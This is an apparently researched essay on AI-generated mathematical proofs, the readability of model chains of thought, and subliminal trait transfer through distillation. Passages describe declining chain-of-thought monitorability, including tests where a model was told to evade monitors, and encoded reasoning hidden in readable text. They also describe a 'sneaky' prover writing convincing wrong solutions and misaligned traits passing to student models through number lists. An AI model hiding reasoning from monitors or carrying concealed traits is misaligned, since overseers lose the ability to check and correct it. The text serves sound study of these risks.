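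Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. OpenAI also revised 14 others. If machines build on their own unchecked results, mistakes are likely to spread from one result to the next, as the sign error did. In this case, the chain was short enough for someone to find the mistake quickly.

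Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. People have to check the rest by reading them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors that may be serious.

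Mathematicians have made slow progress reading the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and he found only one with a Lean proof. Another mathematician found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. In an article that ACS (2026) republished, Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight into the bin.

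But the quality varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the beginning of a new era.

Some mathematicians also suspected that OpenAI's model had come up with a few of the questions itself, because they were extremely specific or had answers that went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people would have to work out why those questions were worth asking, as well as understand the answers, because nobody could explain it to them.

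### Three more claims, one of them secret

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room an infinitely thin needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians had settled it for up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof for any number of dimensions. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain hard problems. OpenAI released the model's output on both, and experts began working out what the results meant.

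The third claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that its equations define something consistent without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out particles without mass. OpenAI said it had proved existence, but kept the 1,147-page proof secret while five physicists examined it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* records that OpenAI's own mathematical advisory group called for the proof's immediate release.

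On 10 November, the committee of physicists endorsed the result as checkable. They had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and they published the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. They said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected to the part that people had to judge. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. He argues that OpenAI has proved only the weak form. Edward Witten and Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the description, seem more impressed than Woit. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone",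 and Jaffe sits on the committee. A million lines of verified code can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what OpenAI has proved.

The committee released the manuscript in late November, along with assessments of OpenAI's related claims about other theories. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessment of the Yang–Mills proof mainly checks that the Lean code matches the claims in English, and that the assessments of the other theories are highly incomplete.

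### Is a proof that nobody understands any use?

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the 1979 paper's three authors, returned to the subject in November 2026. They argue that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof, because readers learn only whether it was verified and a graduate student finds nothing in it to adapt to another problem. They also object to being made to read such proofs, since machines can now produce arguments at almost no cost while people's attention is limited. They suggest that AI companies choose one result, present it at an ordinary meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can answer questions from the audience.

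That is a reasonable test of whether anyone at a company understands a proof. But DeMillo and Lipton undervalue the one bit. Before September, mathematicians didn't know whether to look for a proof that fluids always flow smoothly or for an example of one that doesn't, and now they do. Because of the certificate, they also know that the 166 pages are probably worth reading, which readers of Mochizuki never knew. DeMillo and Lipton also go too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The Navier–Stokes code had run successfully two months before they wrote that.

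De Toffoli and Duede, who are more moderate, accept that the Lean proof is an important contribution because it makes the result certain, but they call it an answer and not yet a solution. A solution would also need an argument that mathematicians could understand and use to make further progress. They expect future AI systems to provide both. Even then, they argue, machines would not have "solved" mathematics in the way some people say they have solved chess, because mathematicians also invent concepts, ask new questions and train students.

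Cohn argues that people can't simply ask for answers and leave the understanding to someone else, because people who lack a crucial piece of understanding often don't know what to ask. He also thinks that learners can't passively receive a deep idea and have to question it and reconstruct it for themselves. Sperber said something similar about all communication. In Cohn's view, current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. People also produce messy first versions, but they try hard not to stop there. When an AI system does stop there, someone else has to clarify the discovery, which earns mathematicians less credit than making one.

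Tao worries that a correct solution may do harm if nobody has digested it. As DeMillo and Lipton summarise his view, traditional mathematics put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining the solutions. When a machine solves a problem in a way that nobody understands, it can "contaminate" the area by discouraging people from looking for more illuminating solutions. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians have often honoured second proofs. The prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, had been proved half a century before Erdős and Atle Selberg found a more elementary proof. A solved problem can therefore stay attractive, but hundreds of them may not if machines solve them faster than people can take an interest.

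OpenAI describes the October manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. On that view, making the proofs understandable comes later, and the company says it will help by paying for workshops and conferences. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says future releases should contain better explanations and citations. In September, OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and sharing results. The group published recommendations on 29 September, and OpenAI says it drew on them for the October release. But OpenAI said the group would have no say in how fast it pursues new results, so the advisers can try to improve how proofs reach people but can't slow the production of proofs to match the number of readers.

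The economist Filipe Campante expects people who can read AI proofs to become more valuable because they are scarce. He and three colleagues ran an experiment in which one group of readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real photographs. Those who had tried to spot the fakes trusted the news less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but they visited the newspaper more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante reasons that when people find it harder to judge what is true, they value anyone who can help, even if that person is struggling too.

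One weakness of the analogy is that mathematicians can often use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, whereas newspaper readers had no program to check whether a photograph was real. Experts would then be needed to explain the results and judge the formal statements, and Campante's prediction holds only if AI systems don't do that work well enough themselves.

### In the ideas or in the writing?

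A paper could be hard to read because it is badly written, which somebody can fix by rewriting it, or because its ideas are foreign to human thinking. If the ideas themselves were beyond people, the paper would be the clearest example so far of knowledge that doesn't fit human concepts.

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the proofs were hard to read because of how they were written. Gómez-Serrano complains that the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't separate the important from the routine or connect its parts, which an editor could also say of a human author's work. He thinks the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting. In the parts of the proof that Bastounis and colleagues examined line by line, they found standard tools of analysis, combined in ways they could follow and compare. OpenAI could describe the central vortex in a paragraph of ordinary English. The five mathematicians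 who digested the May proof found that its crucial ideas came from people.

But the proofs people have digested are probably the easiest ones. Experts who can follow each line may still not see why the whole argument works, just as someone can follow every move of a chess game and miss the plan. Two months after the Navier–Stokes announcement, unlike in May, there was still no widely accepted human version explaining why the proof worked.

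*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests a way to measure the difference. Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand computer programs, asks whether an AI's proof might have an equivalent version that is easier to understand. One sign would be the proof's length, not counting the definitions and theorems it uses from a shared library. If an AI repeats the same manoeuvre fifty times, someone could shorten the proof by defining the manoeuvre once.

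How much a proof can be shortened could help show why it is hard to read. If it becomes much shorter when rewritten in terms mathematicians already use, the trouble lay mainly in the writing. If it becomes short only after someone adds a new definition, the machine has found a new concept, and people can try to learn it. If nobody can shorten it, people may be able to check it without holding the whole argument in their heads. Length is only a rough guide, since a very compressed proof can be harder to read than a longer one, and Letovsky himself thinks comprehensibility and insight may be different things.

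AI systems may do much of the rewriting. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to produce explanatory documents from it. Bastounis and colleagues warn that this brings back the problem of translation, because someone has to check that the new English matches the code. A readable document also doesn't show that anyone has learned from it. A better test would be to give mathematicians new problems before and after they read the explanation and see whether they solve more of them afterward, similar to the test that the grandmasters took with AlphaZero's concepts.

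The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, except that it was very complicated, and he believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the proof may be difficult because too few people learned the ideas behind it, although they could have done so decades ago.

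## Whether reasoning trained on results stays readable

OpenAI published its proofs for mathematicians to read, even if few of them could. A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought before its answer, and often nobody reads it. If human ideas stay understandable only because other people have to learn them, chains of thought should drift away from human language once training stops rewarding models for writing like people. Some have drifted, but the known examples are mostly mixed languages and odd English, which are far from a foreign system of concepts.

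### Why the reasoning starts in human language

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. When someone asks it to work through a problem, it writes roughly what a person would write. Developers then usually train it on example answers that people have written or chosen. This step, supervised fine-tuning, penalises every departure from the wording of the examples.

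The Chinese company DeepSeek left that step out when it trained a model called R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program gave each attempt credit for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. It then compared each attempt's reward, r, with the others:

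advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. The four correct attempts each get an advantage of about 1.73, and the other twelve each get about −0.58. Training makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. The language of the reasoning doesn't affect the calculation.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its steps. The chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

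The model kept to human language as much as it did partly because it started there. A small penalty also discouraged it from moving far from a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty did more to slow the model's changes than to limit their total size.

### A reward for staying in one language

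DeepSeek wanted people to be able to read the reasoning of its next model, R1. It began with thousands of examples written in a conversational style. Some of these came from R1-Zero itself, after human annotators had filtered and corrected them, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes. DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

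If the target language was English, a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 scored 0.9. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward. A correct answer earned a full point, so a correct solution in mixed languages scored higher than a wrong one entirely in English.

To measure how the reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model of seven billion weights with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people preferred the more readable text. The experiment doesn't establish how much the reward lowered R1's own performance.

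The reward also doesn't measure whether anyone could follow the argument. It keeps the model writing in a language that people know, but a chain of random English words would score 1, and so would a chain that skipped every important step.

### Does mixing languages help?

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models at different stages of training mixed languages when solving 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and in English. Qwen2.5-32B, trained only to predict text, mixed languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems. The version further trained on human examples and preferences did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained on outcomes, mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English ones.

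Li and colleagues had less success reproducing DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, while R1, which had the consistency reward, did so on 27.1%. They suggest that the difference may arise because their test always took the model's most probable next word. But R1 used the other language for a smaller share of its text, 0.38% against 0.82% for R1-Zero. The consistency reward is based on word counts, so it does little to discourage frequent, brief switches.

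Many of the language switches had an obvious use. In one Chinese solution, QwQ wrote the English word "undefined" for the result of dividing by zero. The English word is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives and takes one token (a piece of text that a model reads or writes) instead of two. In other cases, the model changed language completely when it got stuck, and often still failed.

When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ from using English on the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. They also trained a small program to predict which language switches would help. Using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points, so the model's own switching was useful but far from ideal.

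A model that has learned to reason with English terms may do badly if they are forbidden after training, even if it could have learned to reason just as well in Chinese. DeepSeek's experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can learn to reason as well without mixing languages, and its mathematics scores barely changed.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that accurate switching between languages is associated with better performance on reasoning tasks, and fluent switching with worse performance. Still, someone who knows both languages can follow most of these passages, and bilingual people mix languages for similar reasons. Such switching changes the vocabulary but stays within human language, so it gives little support to the idea that training on outcomes leads a model to concepts that people lack.

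### Stranger English

Other chains of thought stay in English but are harder to follow. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported unusual vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a passage from o3's successor, GPT-5, that includes the phrases "forging above" and "Ear illusions" shortly before the model turns to its final code.

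A milder version of this problem appears in the text users read. People have built translators for "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models. One turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." Anyone who knows some programming can work out what the original means, but it is longer than the translation.

Two lines of research test how much a reader can get out of such text. One scores a chain of thought by how well it helps a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains from 12 openly available models working on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of a chain, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem.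 To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all the larger models had solved.

GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, came eleventh out of 12 by this measure. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness to the small models, and it hardly changes when they allow for length. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and the most helpful of all. The overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The results show that an accurate model can write reasoning that is unhelpful to weaker models, but not that greater accuracy generally makes reasoning less helpful.

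A model that skips steps beginners need, as experts do, will also score low even if its English is good. Gemma-3-12B came seventh, using an average of 686 tokens where another model used 5,716.

Sullivan and Koller describe a 2025 paper by Jose, who found that frontier models sometimes write seemingly nonsensical passages within otherwise sensible reasoning. The models did considerably worse when these passages were removed. This suggests the passages help the models reach their answers, though deleting part of any text may make it harder for a model to continue from it.

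### What the mathematics of drift proves

Sullivan and Koller also tried to prove that training on outcomes permits this kind of change. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)].

Here z is the chain of thought and y is the answer. P is the probability that people would write that reasoning and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It becomes large when the model almost never writes things that people often write.

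Outcome-based training sets no upper limit on this quantity, because the reward depends only on y, so the probabilities of different chains can change without changing the reward. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples, which are a fixed distance from ordinary human writing. The proof shows what training permits, but Sullivan and Koller stress that reinforcement learning often finds a solution close to the starting model, if one exists.

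They draw a stronger conclusion from another theorem, under which any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. They take this to mean that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem is correct under their definition of drift, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because that definition also includes changes in the answers.

A model's drift can grow even if the wording of its reasoning stays the same. For example, people might get a problem right 60% of the time and make the same mistake the other 40%. If a model writes exactly the chains of thought that people write but is right 90% of the time, its drift is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If it is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 2.1, and the drift goes to infinity as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

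Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model starts from the reasoning that leads people to wrong answers but reaches right ones, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. But a model could instead write new, correct reasoning in clear English. Because people seldom write such reasoning, their measure would also count it as drift, and would score a clear proof of an open problem as badly as gibberish.

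Sullivan and Koller's experiment is more informative. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, either on worked solutions or on outcomes alone, with five runs of each kind per model. Three other models then read part of a chain of thought, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer the model that wrote it would give. For Llama and Gemma, outcome-trained reasoning was harder to follow, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

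They think this is because the task was new to Llama and Gemma, which had to discover how to solve it. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. If so, reasoning will drift most on the problems where models are making discoveries, which is where people would most want to read it. But with only three models and one set of problems, other differences between Qwen and the rest could explain the result.

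The worked solutions also spelled out their intermediate results, which alone may have made the models that imitated them easier to follow. It can be hard to tell whether a model has given words a new meaning or made a mistake. In one example, a Llama model treated the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Sullivan and Koller call this a shift in what the words refer to, but a child could make the same error without giving the words a new meaning.

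### Compression, residue or a new code

There are at least three explanations for strange chains of thought, and they have different implications for whether people could learn from them.

The model may be compressing its reasoning. Long chains take time and money, so developers may penalise length, which rewards dropping articles and filler words. Compressed text should carry more information per token, and removing it should make the answer worse. A patient reader should be able to expand it, as people do with a colleague's lecture notes.

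*Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from* describes a small test of this explanation. If a model packs more into each token, it should use a wider range of tokens more evenly, which would raise the entropy of its token frequencies. Entropy was instead about 0.7 bits per token lower in the outcome-trained version of Qwen3-4B than in a version trained only to follow instructions. The author considers this weak evidence against the explanation, since text written for users contains varied adjectives that make it look good without saying much. Training might first remove these and only later compress the reasoning itself. Checking this would require saved versions of the model from throughout a training run.

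Alternatively, the strange words may be meaningless by-products of training. The advantage in DeepSeek's formula applies to a whole attempt, so a useless word in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful ones. Over many attempts these effects should roughly cancel, because useless words also appear in failures, but some words could survive by chance. If the strange words are meaningless, removing them should not hurt the model's performance, and separate training runs should pick up different ones. Jose's result counts against this explanation, at least for the passages he removed.

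Even meaningless words might help, though, because each additional token gives the model another round of computation. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* includes this possibility in its classification, as a case where important steps happen in the model's activations but don't appear in the text. Researchers could test for it by replacing a strange passage with filler of the same length. If the answer stayed just as accurate, the passage had helped by adding computation rather than through the meaning of its words.

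Or the model may have developed a code in which words have stable meanings that differ from their ordinary ones. Replacing a word with its dictionary synonym should then make the answer worse. People might learn such a code by studying how the model used each word, as they learn any foreign language, unless some words stood for concepts they couldn't grasp.

Sullivan and Koller found that separate outcome-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at reading each other's reasoning than runs trained on worked solutions were. Each run could have developed its own code or picked up its own residue. The result does suggest that the runs were not all heading towards a single, more efficient language.

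In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) use the term "encoded reasoning" for information hidden in text that seems readable. They distinguish it from after-the-fact justification of an answer the model has already reached, and from internalized reasoning, where the model no longer writes out the steps. In all three cases, someone could read every word and still be mistaken about how the model reached its answer.

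All three explanations can be true of the same chain of thought. It is easiest to see why a model would compress its reasoning, but nobody has yet shown that compression accounts for phrases like "Ear illusions". There is even less evidence for a code with stable meanings.

People's private thoughts may not be very tidy either. In a comment under *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), Adele Lopez points out that babbling nonsense in public is embarrassing, but people can hide their incoherence by keeping their chain of thought private. Having to teach a discovery limits what one person can pass to another, but not what goes through the first person's head. It might therefore be fairer to compare a model's chain of thought with a mathematician's scribbles, and its final answer with the published proof.

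### Thinking without words

Some researchers expect models to improve by giving up human language. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) that AI systems will reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. A language model can in principle carry out any computation by writing intermediate results and reading them back, but its methods imitate human thought. Silver and Sutton call it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for such computation (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). They write that better ways of thinking "surely exist", perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities, and that a system that learns for itself could find them.

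Human language seems unlikely to be the best medium for every kind of reasoning. People use algebra, musical notation and circuit diagrams because ordinary sentences are clumsy for some purposes, so a better medium can still be one that people learn. Silver and Sutton's claim doesn't establish how much better the alternatives are, whether training will find them, or whether people could translate the results.

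According to a passage quoted in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, reasoning in human terms reduced the need for AI systems to build their own models of the world. A system without human language would have to replace everything that language provided.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says that the company trains its systems by reinforcement learning from scratch, so they wouldn't even begin with human language. Sequoia is an investor, and its page is better evidence of the plan than of how well it works. AlphaZero showed that this approach can succeed in chess, where the rules determine both what each move does and who wins.

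A model that already knows human language can also do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out. A language model represents its text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them up through many layers. In a standard model, results from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as text. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the vectors that produce it may contain thousands of numbers. The chain of thought is therefore a narrow channel from the model to its own next step, a little like the channels between learners that Prystawski and colleagues simulated.

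A "looped" transformer widens this channel by sending the vectors through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Each pass is a step of reasoning that leaves no text behind, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Researchers sometimes call these unwritten intermediate results "neuralese". Looped models are attractive mainly because, in some studies, they have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

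OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, the model that wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Several safety researchers objected, mainly because they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and he and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Every language model does some unwritten computation between one word and the next, so Astra differs from earlier models in degree.

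When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include information that would reveal a problem. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

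A chain of thought can be in excellent English and still leave out what a monitor needs to know, which is a different problem from strange vocabulary. In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to the looping either, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

People can't follow reasoning in vectors just by looking at it, but they may still be able to understand the ideas. AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves in words, yet Schut and colleagues used a good deal of mathematics to find teachable chess concepts in its activations. A company that replaced written reasoning with vectors would give up reasoning that people can often read and would have to rely on specialists, who can sometimes decode the vectors.

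### Giving the model a reader

Rewarding only correct answers removes the pressure on a model to make its reasoning understandable, and researchers have tried to restore it by training the model to convince a verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) first confirmed the problem by training a model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarding only correct answers. The model wrote longer solutions and solved the same problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

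The team then paired the model, called the prover, with a much smaller verifier that estimated whether a solution was correct. The prover had to write convincing solutions that were correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The team trained the verifier to tell the two apart, then trained the prover to convince the improved verifier, and repeated the cycle for several rounds. The sneaky role gave the verifier more practice at rejecting wrong solutions that sound right.

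In the version that worked best, any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average received a reward of −1, whether or not it was correct. Above that level, being more convincing raised a helpful prover's reward if its answer was right and lowered it if the answer was wrong. A correct solution that the verifier couldn't follow therefore earned no more than a failed one. This is a small-scale version of the social transmission bottleneck, in which a discovery has no value unless a less capable learner can understand it.

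By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The prover was considerably more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The verifier's size mattered too. The method made solutions clear to people when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because such a weak verifier can't check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions stayed accurate but were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself.

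The study tested whether people could check solutions quickly, which requires less than understanding them. The problems were easy, and the researchers already knew the answers. On an open research problem, they would need another way to check whether the prover was right, such as a Lean checker, before they could reward it for being right.

Roytburg and colleagues built on this work, without the sneaky prover, to measure how much a chain of thought helps weaker models. Their score also gave some indication of whether a weak model could verify mathematical or logical reasoning, but it was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts. The score could in principle serve as a reward. Roytburg and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who in 2026 trained models to write reasoning that helps others. This made the models more capable, but the study did not show that their reasoning became more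 legible.

If a grader scores the chain of thought for readability, the model learns to write what the grader likes, which may be a tidier or more innocent account than the truth. DeepSeek had a similar concern about interfering with R1's reasoning, so it showed its helpfulness grader only the final summary, though its safety grader saw the reasoning as well. Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes one incentive to write a misleading account, but it also means that no grader will penalize the writing if it becomes strange.

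Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting the model reason as it likes and training it to write a separate demonstration that its answer is correct. Mathematicians already work like this when they leave their false starts out of a published proof. A reader can learn a theorem from a good proof even if its author found the result another way. But a convincing explanation written afterwards is much less useful to someone who wants to know why an AI agent took a particular action, because the explanation may have had nothing to do with the decision.

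## What models pass to other models without words

People who want to learn from a model have to read what it writes, watch what it does or decode its activations. But a developer can copy the model's weights directly into another model of the same design. In Thompson and Griffiths's arrowhead equation, this sets the copying noise to zero, which removes the pull towards what the learner finds intuitive.

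But developers often want to pass knowledge to a model of a different size or design, or to pass on only part of it. They then usually train the new model, the student, on text written by the old one, the teacher. Researchers call this distillation. It resembles human teaching because the student sees only the teacher's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student can learn more than the output expresses, an effect they called subliminal learning.

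### A preference hidden in numbers

The researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a standing instruction to love owls. They asked this teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a Spanish news agency report on the study's publication in *Nature* in April 2026. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no animal preference, named it 12% of the time. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees. Students of a teacher that encouraged crime and violence also picked up that tendency, even though the researchers had removed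 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, and it depended on how the numbers were arranged. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing when the teacher writes text. This makes it unlikely that a few particular numbers served as a code for "owl".

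### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student's weights in the teacher's direction if both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let d be the list of small changes that turned the base model into the teacher. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. A student that starts from the base model and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. Comparing this change with the teacher's gives

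d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about.

A toy model with two weights shows how training on numbers can also change a preference for owls. The model's answer to a number question is the first weight plus twice the second, and its preference for owls is the second weight alone. The teacher's second weight is 1 higher than the base model's, which raises its number answers by 2. The student starts as a copy of the base model and is trained to match those answers. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so the first rises by 0.4 and the second by 0.8. The student's preference for owls therefore rises by 0.8, although no training example mentioned owls. If numbers and owls depended on separate weights, learning the numbers would leave the preference for owls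 unchanged.

The theorem is about weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's preference. If liking for owls equaled the second weight minus three times the first, the same student would like owls 0.4 less than before. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher had only received an instruction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for cases where the teacher's trait comes from an instruction. They measured how an instruction to love an animal changed a model's activations on average. This average change is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the students disappeared.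 Students of the unaltered teacher developed a closely aligned vector of their own, while students trained on neutral numbers did not. Undoing the students' change along that vector removed more than half of their new behaviour.

The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the animal's vector to the model didn't make it name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. Different models represent the same animal with different vectors, which would explain why they learn so little from each other's numbers.

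### A fragile effect

Subliminal learning is easy to miss. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes student models trained on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student that could change all its weights freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student that could change each table of weights in only one direction. These are best cases, because the paper reports each kind of student at the training speed that gave the strongest effect. Many students also answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned their teacher's animal in everyday answers.

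Even the unrestricted student acquired a strong preference for cats when it was trained on 500,000 lists. Repeating a smaller set many times worked much less well. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with plenty of freedom and few examples can memorise the lists one by one. If its freedom is limited, or there are too many lists to memorise, it has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, and a preference for cats seems to be one. If they are right, models have something like a bottleneck of their own, where limits on the learner favour simple, general traits over details.

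*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether the teacher and student have to share a starting point, using small open models whose training could be compared in detail. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but it made a very large difference in Pythia and a smaller one in OLMo, another family of models.

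Tang and colleagues also found that the order of the numbers doesn't always matter. They replaced each number with one drawn at random, weighted by how often each number had come first in the teacher's replies. These scrambled lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So at least part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. A person could detect that with a spreadsheet, but they still wouldn't know that it meant a love of dogs or elephants.

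Different models learned from each other more reliably when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. But those probabilities cover animal names, even when the text contains none. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the comparison between one small and one larger Pythia model, almost none of the preference transferred.

### From preferences to skills

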